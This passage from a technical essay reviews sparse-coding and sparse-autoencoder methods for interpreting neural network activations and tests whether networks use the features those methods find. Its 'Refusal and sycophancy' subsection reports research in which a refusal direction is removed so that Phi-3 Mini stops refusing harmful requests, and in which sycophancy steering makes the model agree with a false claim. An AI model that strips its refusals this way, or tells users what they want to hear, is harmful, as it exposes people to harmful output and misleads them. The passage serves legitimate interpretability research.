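$$\alpha\Bigl(\tau\|z\|_1+\tfrac{1-\tau}{2}\|z\|_2^2\Bigr).$$

The squared penalty spreads weight over similar atoms. Any split of a weight between two identical atoms gives the same L1 penalty, but an equal split gives the lowest squared penalty. PaCE then subtracts the undesirable atoms, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the result to the next layer.

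Luo and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the large dictionary with the phrase "red apple". Suppose "red" has the direction $(1,0)$ and "apple" has $(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is their sum, $(1.6,0.8)$. A common way to remove "red" is to delete everything along its direction, but this leaves $(0,0.8)$ because it also removes the part of "apple" that overlaps with "red". A solver given both atoms finds weights of 1 and 1, so subtracting "red" leaves exactly "apple", $(0.6,0.8)$.

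PaCE keeps the solver's residual, because it may contain grammar and other information that no word in the dictionary describes. But this also leaves some of the removed concept in the activation. If the solver minimizes half the squared error plus an L1 penalty with coefficient 0.16, both weights in the example shrink to 0.9, so a tenth of "red" remains.

Luo and colleagues report that PaCE did better than earlier methods at making responses less toxic and more faithful and at changing their sentiment, with comparable language ability. These results support PaCE as a way to control a model. They are weaker evidence that the model's own features correspond to English words, since removing a direction can change behaviour even if that direction overlaps with several features. Neither PaCE nor SpLiCE can reveal a feature if its dictionary has no word for it.

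### Atoms that are either on or off

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, remove the weights. They compare an activation with every atom by cosine similarity, choose the $k$ closest and replace the activation with their plain sum:

$$\hat x=\sum_{i\in S}d_i .$$

The atoms can have any length, but each is either fully present or absent, so researchers don't have to guess what a small weight means.

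Tamkin and colleagues insert this coarse approximation after the attention heads or MLPs. An existing network works badly with it, so they train the whole network further. The loss combines next-token prediction with the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Among the atoms, only the chosen ones receive gradients. Training the atoms alone and leaving the rest of the network unchanged gave significantly worse results.

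The first experiment used a small transformer trained on sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states. Each attention head and MLP could use only one atom at a time. Many of the MLP atoms each corresponded to a single state. They detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. Replacing one state's MLP atoms with another's shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the second state.

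Using one atom at a time limits how much information the model can pass on. Choosing one atom out of 10,000 conveys at most about 13 bits, while a vector of 128 numbers at only four bits each conveys up to 512. The original model produced valid transitions between states 97% of the time. The model with these clear atoms, used one at a time, did so only 64% of the time, but with 128 atoms at a time it reached 96%.

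The same happened with real text. A language model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia articles after ordinary training. After retraining with eight atoms per attention head, its loss was 2.74, slightly worse than the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues could steer the model towards topics such as dragons by switching on the right atoms from the smaller vocabulary. But the atoms describe the retrained network, which may compute things differently from the original.

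### Groups of atoms

Some features may need more than one dimension, as Engels and colleagues argued for the days of the week. A dictionary can represent such a feature with a group of atoms that span a subspace. The code should then use few groups, with no limit on the number of atoms inside a group. Statisticians call a standard penalty for this the group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006:

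$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\|z_g\|_2 ,$$

where $z_g$ contains the weights of group $g$. If every group has one atom, this is the ordinary L1 problem.

The L1 and group penalties treat a circular feature differently. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular atoms, so that a point on the circle is $\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v$. The L1 penalty is $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, which is 1 at the atoms and 1.41 halfway between them. An SAE can reduce this penalty by placing more atoms around the circle. The group penalty is $\sqrt{\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta}=1$ everywhere, so one plane is enough.

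ISTA needs only a small change. After the gradient step, it shortens each group's vector of weights $u_g$ as a whole:

$$z_g\leftarrow\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\|u_g\|_2}\Bigr)u_g .$$

With a threshold of 1, weights of $(3,4)$ become $(2.4,3.2)$, which keeps the angle within the plane. Ordinary ISTA would give $(2,3)$, which changes the angle. Greedy solvers can also work with groups. If each group's atoms are orthonormal, the solver picks the group with the largest $\|D_g^\top r\|_2$ and subtracts the residual's projection onto that group's subspace.

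Rotating $u$ and $v$ within their plane changes neither the reconstruction nor the group penalty, so the method can at best identify the plane, not the individual atoms. This is appropriate for a true circle, but if the plane contains two separate features, the method can't tell them apart.

Researchers also have to choose the group size. Larger groups fit any vector better, because a random subspace of $p$ dimensions captures on average $p/d$ of a vector's squared length. Comparing methods by their number of active groups would therefore favour large groups, so counting all the active weights is fairer. The weekday circle is also weak evidence for groups, since Gupta and colleagues found that the model treats the days as seven separate states.

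### Codes that depend on their neighbours

Mencattini and colleagues keep single directions as atoms but link the codes of neighbouring image patches. An SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches of an image doesn't change it. The sparsity penalty corresponds to assuming that each patch selects its concepts independently, but real objects extend over many patches. The paper argues that this mismatch makes SAEs more likely to split a concept between several atoms, each with gaps in its activation map.

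Their alternative, SPATIAL-SAE, writes the code of patch $i$ as $z_i=s_i+r_i$, where $s_i$ should resemble the neighbours' codes and $r_i$ contains local details such as edges. In addition to the reconstruction error and the L1 penalties, the loss contains

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Bigl[\sum_{i\sim j}w_{ij}\|s_i-s_j\|_2^2+\kappa\sum_i\|r_i\|_2^2-\sum_{i\sim j}w_{ij}\|r_i-r_j\|_2^2\Bigr].$$

The sums over $i\sim j$ are over neighbouring patches. The first term penalises differences between smooth codes, and the last rewards differences between local ones. The constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep the local terms from becoming negative. For three patches in a row with $w_{ij}=1$, the first term is $\mu$ if a smooth atom has weights 1, 0 and 1, and zero if the weights are 1, 1 and 1. An ordinary SAE's loss has no term that favours filling the gap.

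The encoder first predicts $s_i$ from the neighbouring patches, without using patch $i$. It subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the activation and encodes the rest as $r_i$, with a separate set of atoms.

Mencattini and colleagues compared SPATIAL-SAE with ordinary SAEs on synthetic images, using 300 matched runs for each of four activation functions. Measured by the mean correlation coefficient, SPATIAL-SAE recovered the true codes better in every comparison with TopK and BatchTopK, 98.7% of those with JumpReLU and 85.7% of those with ReLU. Its reconstructions were always better with JumpReLU and always worse with the other three. The synthetic images contained both smooth and local concepts, which suits the method, although the researchers deliberately didn't generate them from its exact assumptions. In a comparison with an otherwise identical model with $\mu=0$, the spatial penalty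 raised the F1 score for detecting active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points.

The DINOv2 experiments used images in which people had outlined the objects. With TopK, the best atom for each class reached 65.4% of a linear probe's F1 score, compared with 57.5% for an ordinary SAE. A measure of the codes' consistency within an object rose from 15.5 to 25.9, but the loss rewards something close to this. The gain in F1 is more informative, though smoothing improves results on any test based on large connected regions. Averaging an ordinary SAE's maps over neighbouring patches would show how much of the gain requires different atoms.

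The method loses fine detail. The ordinary SAE explained more variance, by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that vary quickly. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they consider concepts mostly smooth, an assumption that is more plausible for grass or ceilings than for thin or small objects. An atom's weight on a patch also no longer depends only on that patch, so a filled-in map doesn't guarantee that every patch contained evidence of the concept.

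| Method | Constraint | Solver for the codes | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITDA | atoms are stored activations | matching pursuit or OMP | none, only a pass through about a million activations |
| RA-SAE | atoms are close to mixtures of cluster centres | one-pass encoder | k-means, then gradient descent |
| Semi-NMF | no negative weights | iterative | atoms and codes |
| Convex NMF | atoms are mixtures of activations, no negative weights | iterative | mixtures and codes |
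| SpLiCE | atoms are CLIP's vectors for words and phrases | non-negative L1 solver | none |
| PaCE | atoms are directions for 40,000 words | elastic net solver | none, but GPT-4 writes the texts behind each atom |
| Codebook features | every weight is 0 or 1 | $k$ highest cosine similarities | atoms and the network itself |
| Group-sparse coding | few active groups of atoms | group ISTA or greedy selection | only if the atoms are unknown |
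| SPATIAL-SAE | linked codes for neighbouring patches | encoder that reads the neighbours first | gradient descent |

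## Whether the network uses the features a solver finds

A solver can produce a sparse and accurate code that has little to do with how the network works. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry in 2023 in explaining why they preferred an SAE to the classical methods they had tried. They wrote that iterative methods might be "too strong" because they might "recover features from the activations which the model itself cannot access".

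They argue that a network probably doesn't use a feature that only an iterative solver can detect, because the network can't detect it. A network processes its activations with simple operations, mostly matrix multiplications followed by a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, so it can't be doing exact sparse recovery, which is NP-hard. They consider an SAE safer because its architecture is very similar to that of an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at separating overlapping features.

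### What a transformer can detect

The NP-hardness of sparse coding doesn't show that a network can't compute the codes a solver finds. It rules out a fast method that finds the sparsest code for every input, but OMP and FISTA don't do that either. They run in a reasonable time and fail on some inputs, and the network only has to match them. It can't copy them step by step, since OMP takes 50 steps to find a code with 50 atoms and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers. But a few trained steps of LISTA can replace many ordinary ones, and training a network might have a similar effect.

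The comparison with an MLP layer also understates what the network can compute. An SAE's encoder outputs one thresholded dot product per atom, whereas an MLP layer sums the outputs of thousands of neurons and the next layer applies another nonlinear function to the result. This computation is closer to the MLP encoder of O'Neill and colleagues, which recovered synthetic codes better than an ordinary encoder did.

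The three directions 120 degrees apart show what a second layer can add. No linear map followed by a ReLU reads feature 1 correctly in every case. Two layers can, if at most two features are active and no weight is negative:

$$h=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\tfrac23(d_3-d_2)^\top x\bigr),\qquad z_1=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\tfrac23(d_1-d_3)^\top x+h\bigr).$$

The two linear maps compute $z_3-z_2$ and $z_1-z_3$. For the codes $(1,3,0)$, $(1,0,3)$ and $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the result is correctly 1, 1 and 0, although no straight line could separate their activations. In a transformer, one MLP could write $h$ to the residual stream and the next could read it together with $x$. Doing this for every feature in a large dictionary would take far too many neurons, but a network might do it for the features where mistakes matter most.

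Theoretical work on computation in superposition asks how a network can calculate with overlapping features. Bricken and colleagues describe it as a "noisy simulation", in which a small network approximates a much larger and much sparser one. In 2024 Kaarel Hänni and colleagues constructed such networks mathematically, including layers that remove interference before it builds up. These constructions don't need an iterative solver, but they do more than read each feature once. They prove that such networks are possible, not that training produces them. My best summary of the theory would be

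 that a network can probably detect more features than a one-pass encoder can, and fewer than a perfect solver.

Smith, who ran the early gradient pursuit experiments, called the objection reasonable in theory but had seen no empirical evidence for or against it. He didn't want to rule out that other methods would work much better than SAEs, as they do on most other sparse approximation problems. He also thought the objection applied much less to his own approach, because it keeps the dictionary an SAE has learned. This restricts the solver to atoms that a one-pass encoder has learned to detect. But the solver can still use an atom to represent an activation for which the encoder sets that atom's coefficient to zero, so the concern remains for individual codes.

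### Effects without detection

A network can store a feature without being able to read it, and a feature can affect the output even if nothing in the network detects it. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the path from the MLP's activations to the scores for the next token is approximately linear. If $u$ is the vector for one possible next token, its score includes

$$u^\top x=\sum_i z_i\,(u^\top d_i).$$

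Every stored feature that isn't perpendicular to $u$ changes the score. But if "using" a feature means having a later neuron that responds to it, this network uses none of the features in its MLP layer. The network applies no nonlinearity to these activations except normalisation and the final conversion of scores to probabilities, so even the ReLU in an SAE's encoder adds a nonlinear step that the network lacks.

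Accurate weights matter for explaining such effects. Let $x=d_1+d_2$ in the 120-degree example, and let $u=d_1$. Feature 1 contributes 1 to the score and feature 2 contributes −0.5, for a total of 0.5. A solver's code of $(1,1,0)$ gives these contributions, while the encoder's code of $(0.5,0.5,0)$ gives half of each and leaves half of the score unexplained.

But we can't tell which of two exact codes is right by adding up contributions. The vector $(2.6,0.8)$ from the discussion of uniqueness equals both $2a_1+a_2$ and $2.6a_1+0.8a_3$. Both codes produce the same reconstruction, so the network's output and the loss recovered are the same with either. A high loss recovered is therefore weak evidence of which atoms the network uses as units.

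Bricken and colleagues tested whether the network uses the features by changing one atom at a time. Their SAE was trained only on activations, so its atoms could have described patterns in the text that the network didn't use. They subtracted the Arabic script atom's contribution and ran the rest of the model. Tokens in Arabic script became less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. They also had the model continue a list of numbers with the atom set to its highest observed value, and the resulting text fitted their interpretation of the atom.

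This is good evidence for the atom, but it can't settle the dispute over solvers. Adding a fixed amount of an atom tests only its direction, which is the same whichever method computes the code. Subtracting the atom scaled by its weight depends on the code, but removing part of an activation can change the output even if the feature was absent.

### Taking steering vectors apart

Researchers have used solvers most directly on steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They often compute a steering vector by taking pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, subtracting one activation from the other and averaging the differences. Writing the vector as a sum of a few atoms should show what it does, and steering with that sum tests whether the atoms have the same effect as the original vector.

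In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why an SAE's encoder is a poor tool for decomposing steering vectors. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the encoder's output for this vector with its output for a vector of zeros, which should activate no atoms. Four of the five strongest atoms were the same, and the strongest had a weight of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector.

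The encoder's bias causes this. Activations contain a component $c$ that is present whatever the prompt, and the encoder learns a bias $b$ that cancels it, so that $w^\top c+b\approx0$ for an atom with encoder vector $w$. Subtracting two activations removes $c$ but not $b$. For a steering vector $v$ the encoder therefore computes

$$w^\top v+b ,$$

and if $v$ is short, $b$ dominates. Stretching $v$ to the length of a normal activation makes $w^\top v$ larger but doesn't bring back $c$. A solver such as gradient pursuit has no encoder bias, and it gives a vector of zeros an empty code.

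Negative weights are harder to deal with. A feature that is stronger in the subtracted (negative) prompts should have a negative weight in the steering vector, but an SAE can't assign one. Of the atoms active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The SAE may activate the wrong atom instead. One atom was strongly active on the negative prompts, and another, with a cosine similarity of −0.82 to it, was rarely active on either kind. The encoder included the second atom in its decomposition of the steering vector.

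Non-negative gradient pursuit can make the same mistake. Suppose the dictionary contains $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(-0.8,0.6)$, and the steering vector is $-a$. Its inner products with $a$ and $b$ are −1 and 0.8, so the non-negative rule selects $b$. Allowing negative coefficients fixes this example but brings back errors such as explaining $d_1+d_2$ as a negative amount of $d_3$. Mayne and colleagues note that other solvers avoid the problem with the bias but must still deal with negative weights, though they didn't test any. They suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the codes, although this introduces the SAE's errors twice.

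An earlier experiment by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind supports the point about negative weights. They encoded ordinary activations from GPT-2 XL and looked for atoms that could replace two known steering vectors. For anger, a single atom worked better than the original vector. For weddings, hand-picked atoms from the positive prompt worked much worse than the original vector, but adding the three to five strongest atoms from the negative prompt greatly improved the results.

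### Refusal and sycophancy

Participants in Nanda's research training programme used gradient pursuit on steering vectors in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They started with a refusal direction, which makes a model stop refusing harmful requests when it is removed from the residual stream at every layer. They extracted this direction by comparing the original model's weights with those of a version that someone had already modified to remove it.

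Gradient pursuit rebuilt the direction from two SAE atoms. Both atoms seemed to relate to refusal, judging by the texts that activated them most, and one responded more to apologies. Removing the reconstructed direction worked better than removing the original, and nearly as well as removing a direction trained for the purpose. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't drop.

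The team warned that the result might not be robust. They used only 100 test requests and one automatic safety classifier, the results got worse with more or fewer atoms, and the original direction may not have been a good one. A reconstruction that works better than its target is also not a fully faithful description of it.

The experiment is a rare comparison of methods on the same dictionary. FISTA selected the same two atoms once the team had tuned its penalty to give two. The SAE's own encoder also selected them when the team encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the average codes, much as Mayne and colleagues suggest. The result supports the choice of these two atoms but doesn't favour a solver over an encoder used in this way.

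The method worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gradient pursuit gave three atoms, none of them obviously about flattery. One was active on answers, some of them wrong, another apparently on repeated phrases, and the third on multiple-choice questions after the answer. When a user said that everyone should eat candy for every meal, the original vector made the model agree. With the reconstruction, one reply was "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea", followed by a reason.

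One of the three atoms could also be used to answer MMLU questions. Choosing the answer on which it was most active was correct for 56.1% of questions, compared with 68.8% for the model itself. Three other atoms did equally well, and the result didn't carry over to a test of truthfulness. On Google's Gemma and Gemma 2 models, the team found no sparse combination of atoms that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

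These failures could come from the dictionary, the solver or the steering vector. Or sycophancy may not be a sum of a few features.

### SAEs against linear probes

If an SAE finds the features a network uses, its codes should help with practical tasks, such as detecting a property of a text from the model's activations. The simplest alternative to using the codes is a linear probe on the raw activations.

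*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAEs with probes. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the probes did better on classification tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. This result counts against SAEs as a practical tool, but it is less informative about the network's own features, because a probe can also pick up information that the network stores but never uses.

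Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that the failures don't refute superposition. They blame the SAE's encoder for fitting the combinations of features that were common in training, but their own experiments mostly point to bad dictionaries. Their probing tests on real models included no new combinations of concepts, so the results don't address the criticism about unfamiliar data.

### Dictionaries with random parts

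A stronger challenge is that the usual tests may not detect real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts kept random. If the tests work, these SAEs should do much worse than ordinary ones.

The experiments used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms and 500 million training tokens. One version had random atoms that never changed, so only the encoder could learn. Another had fixed random encoder vectors and learned only the thresholds and the decoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the atoms move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

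The soft-frozen version did almost as well as full training. In a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. In BatchTopK SAEs, automatic descriptions of its atoms scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. It also matched or beat full training on RAVEL, the SAEBench test in which researchers edit a single attribute of an entity.

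However, "soft-frozen" atoms need not be random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so each atom can turn a long way towards any one feature.

With fully random atoms, explained variance fell to 58% and RAVEL scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. With a fully random encoder, explained variance fell to 60% and RAVEL scores fell to 0.63. About 30% of the atoms with random encoder vectors still had description scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

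Sparse probing was the least demanding test. With an L0 of 225, the best single atom for a concept reached an accuracy of 0.70 in both the ordinary SAE and the SAE with random atoms, and 0.65 in the SAE with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some atoms will match a concept by chance. The encoder in the SAE with random atoms could also learn when each atom should be active, which is all that sparse probing measures.

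They also tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues say their work is a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The criticism also applies to solver-based methods, because Valentin and colleagues judged K-SVD dictionaries with several of the same tests, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues relied on sparse probing for real models. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a solver's codes.

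### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

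A language model described 100 atoms from each SAE and then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random input vector. In smaller models the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues in which scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

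The atoms still differed in a way the description scores didn't reflect. In random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

A random network can preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. If $x=Dz$, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

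$$Wx=(WD)\,z ,$$

which is a sum of different atoms with the same sparse code. The ReLU complicates this, but in toy experiments random MLPs seemed to preserve the structure or even add to it. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect explains their results, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

One-pass encoders find describable atoms even in untrained networks, which weakens the case for the SAE as the safe choice. Bricken and colleagues hoped that such an encoder would be too weak to find features that the network can't access. It may miss some of those features, but it can still find patterns that come from the text alone. Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues tried an iterative solver, so it isn't known whether one would be more prone to finding such patterns.

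### Choosing atoms by their effect on the loss

A method can take effects on the model's predictions into account when it chooses atoms, instead of testing for them afterwards. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) did this with the gradient SAE, or g-SAE, in *Features that Make a Difference*. They had found that changes of the same size to an activation could differ in their effect on predictions by as much as three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. An ordinary reconstruction error therefore doesn't distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones.

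Where a TopK SAE ranks atoms by their weights $z_i$, a g-SAE ranks them by

$$z_i\,\bigl(1+\beta\,|d_i^\top\nabla_x\mathcal L|\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's prediction loss and $\nabla_x\mathcal L$ is its gradient with respect to the activation. The product $z_i\,|d_i^\top\nabla_x\mathcal L|$ estimates how much the loss would change if the atom's contribution disappeared. Suppose one atom has a weight of 3 and a gradient term $\beta|d_i^\top\nabla_x\mathcal L|$ of 0.5, and another has a weight of 2 and a gradient term of 3. The scores are 4.5 and 8, so the g-SAE prefers the atom with the smaller weight. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^5$, which sounds extreme, but typical values of $|d_i^\top\nabla_x\mathcal L|$ were only 2 to 3 times $10^{-5}$.

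On GPT-2, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the prediction loss slightly less. Adding a g-SAE atom's direction to an activation increased the probability of the tokens associated with that atom over five times as much, on average, as adding a TopK atom's direction did for its tokens. Most of this difference arose because fewer g-SAE atoms had no effect, not because some were unusually powerful. Three raters who didn't know which SAE an atom came from found both kinds about equally easy to interpret.

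These results suggest that using information about effects produces better atoms for steering, at least for single tokens. However, the gradient is accurate only for small changes. It also depends on the actual next token in the text, which isn't part of the network's input when it computes the activation. A g-SAE's code can therefore contain information the network didn't have, which is close to what Bricken and colleagues feared from strong solvers.

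### Blind and causal comparisons

Researchers have compared solver codes with encoder codes on the same dictionary mainly by replacing the whole activation with each code's reconstruction. Smith and Mendoza-Smith both found that the solver's reconstruction preserved the model's predictions better. This tests the sum of the selected atoms, not the choice of each one. The refusal experiment also intervened on the network, but the methods selected the same atoms, so it could not compare different choices.

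Valentin and colleagues ran causal tests that change or remove individual atoms, and K-SVD did well. But the dictionaries differed as well as the solvers, so the results don't isolate the solver's effect. O'Neill and colleagues scored descriptions automatically, but they also compared different dictionaries.

People have rated gated SAEs and g-SAEs in blind studies, but these compared SAEs with other SAEs. Smith checked a few atoms under gradient pursuit without blinding, and said a systematic double-blind comparison would take his team too much time.

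The most informative cases would be tokens where an encoder gives an atom zero weight and a solver gives it a large one. Raters who don't know which method was used could judge whether the atom's usual meaning is present in the text. An experimenter could also subtract the atom at those tokens and check whether the model's predictions change in the same way as on tokens where both methods activate it. Neither Smith nor Mendoza-Smith reports such a test.
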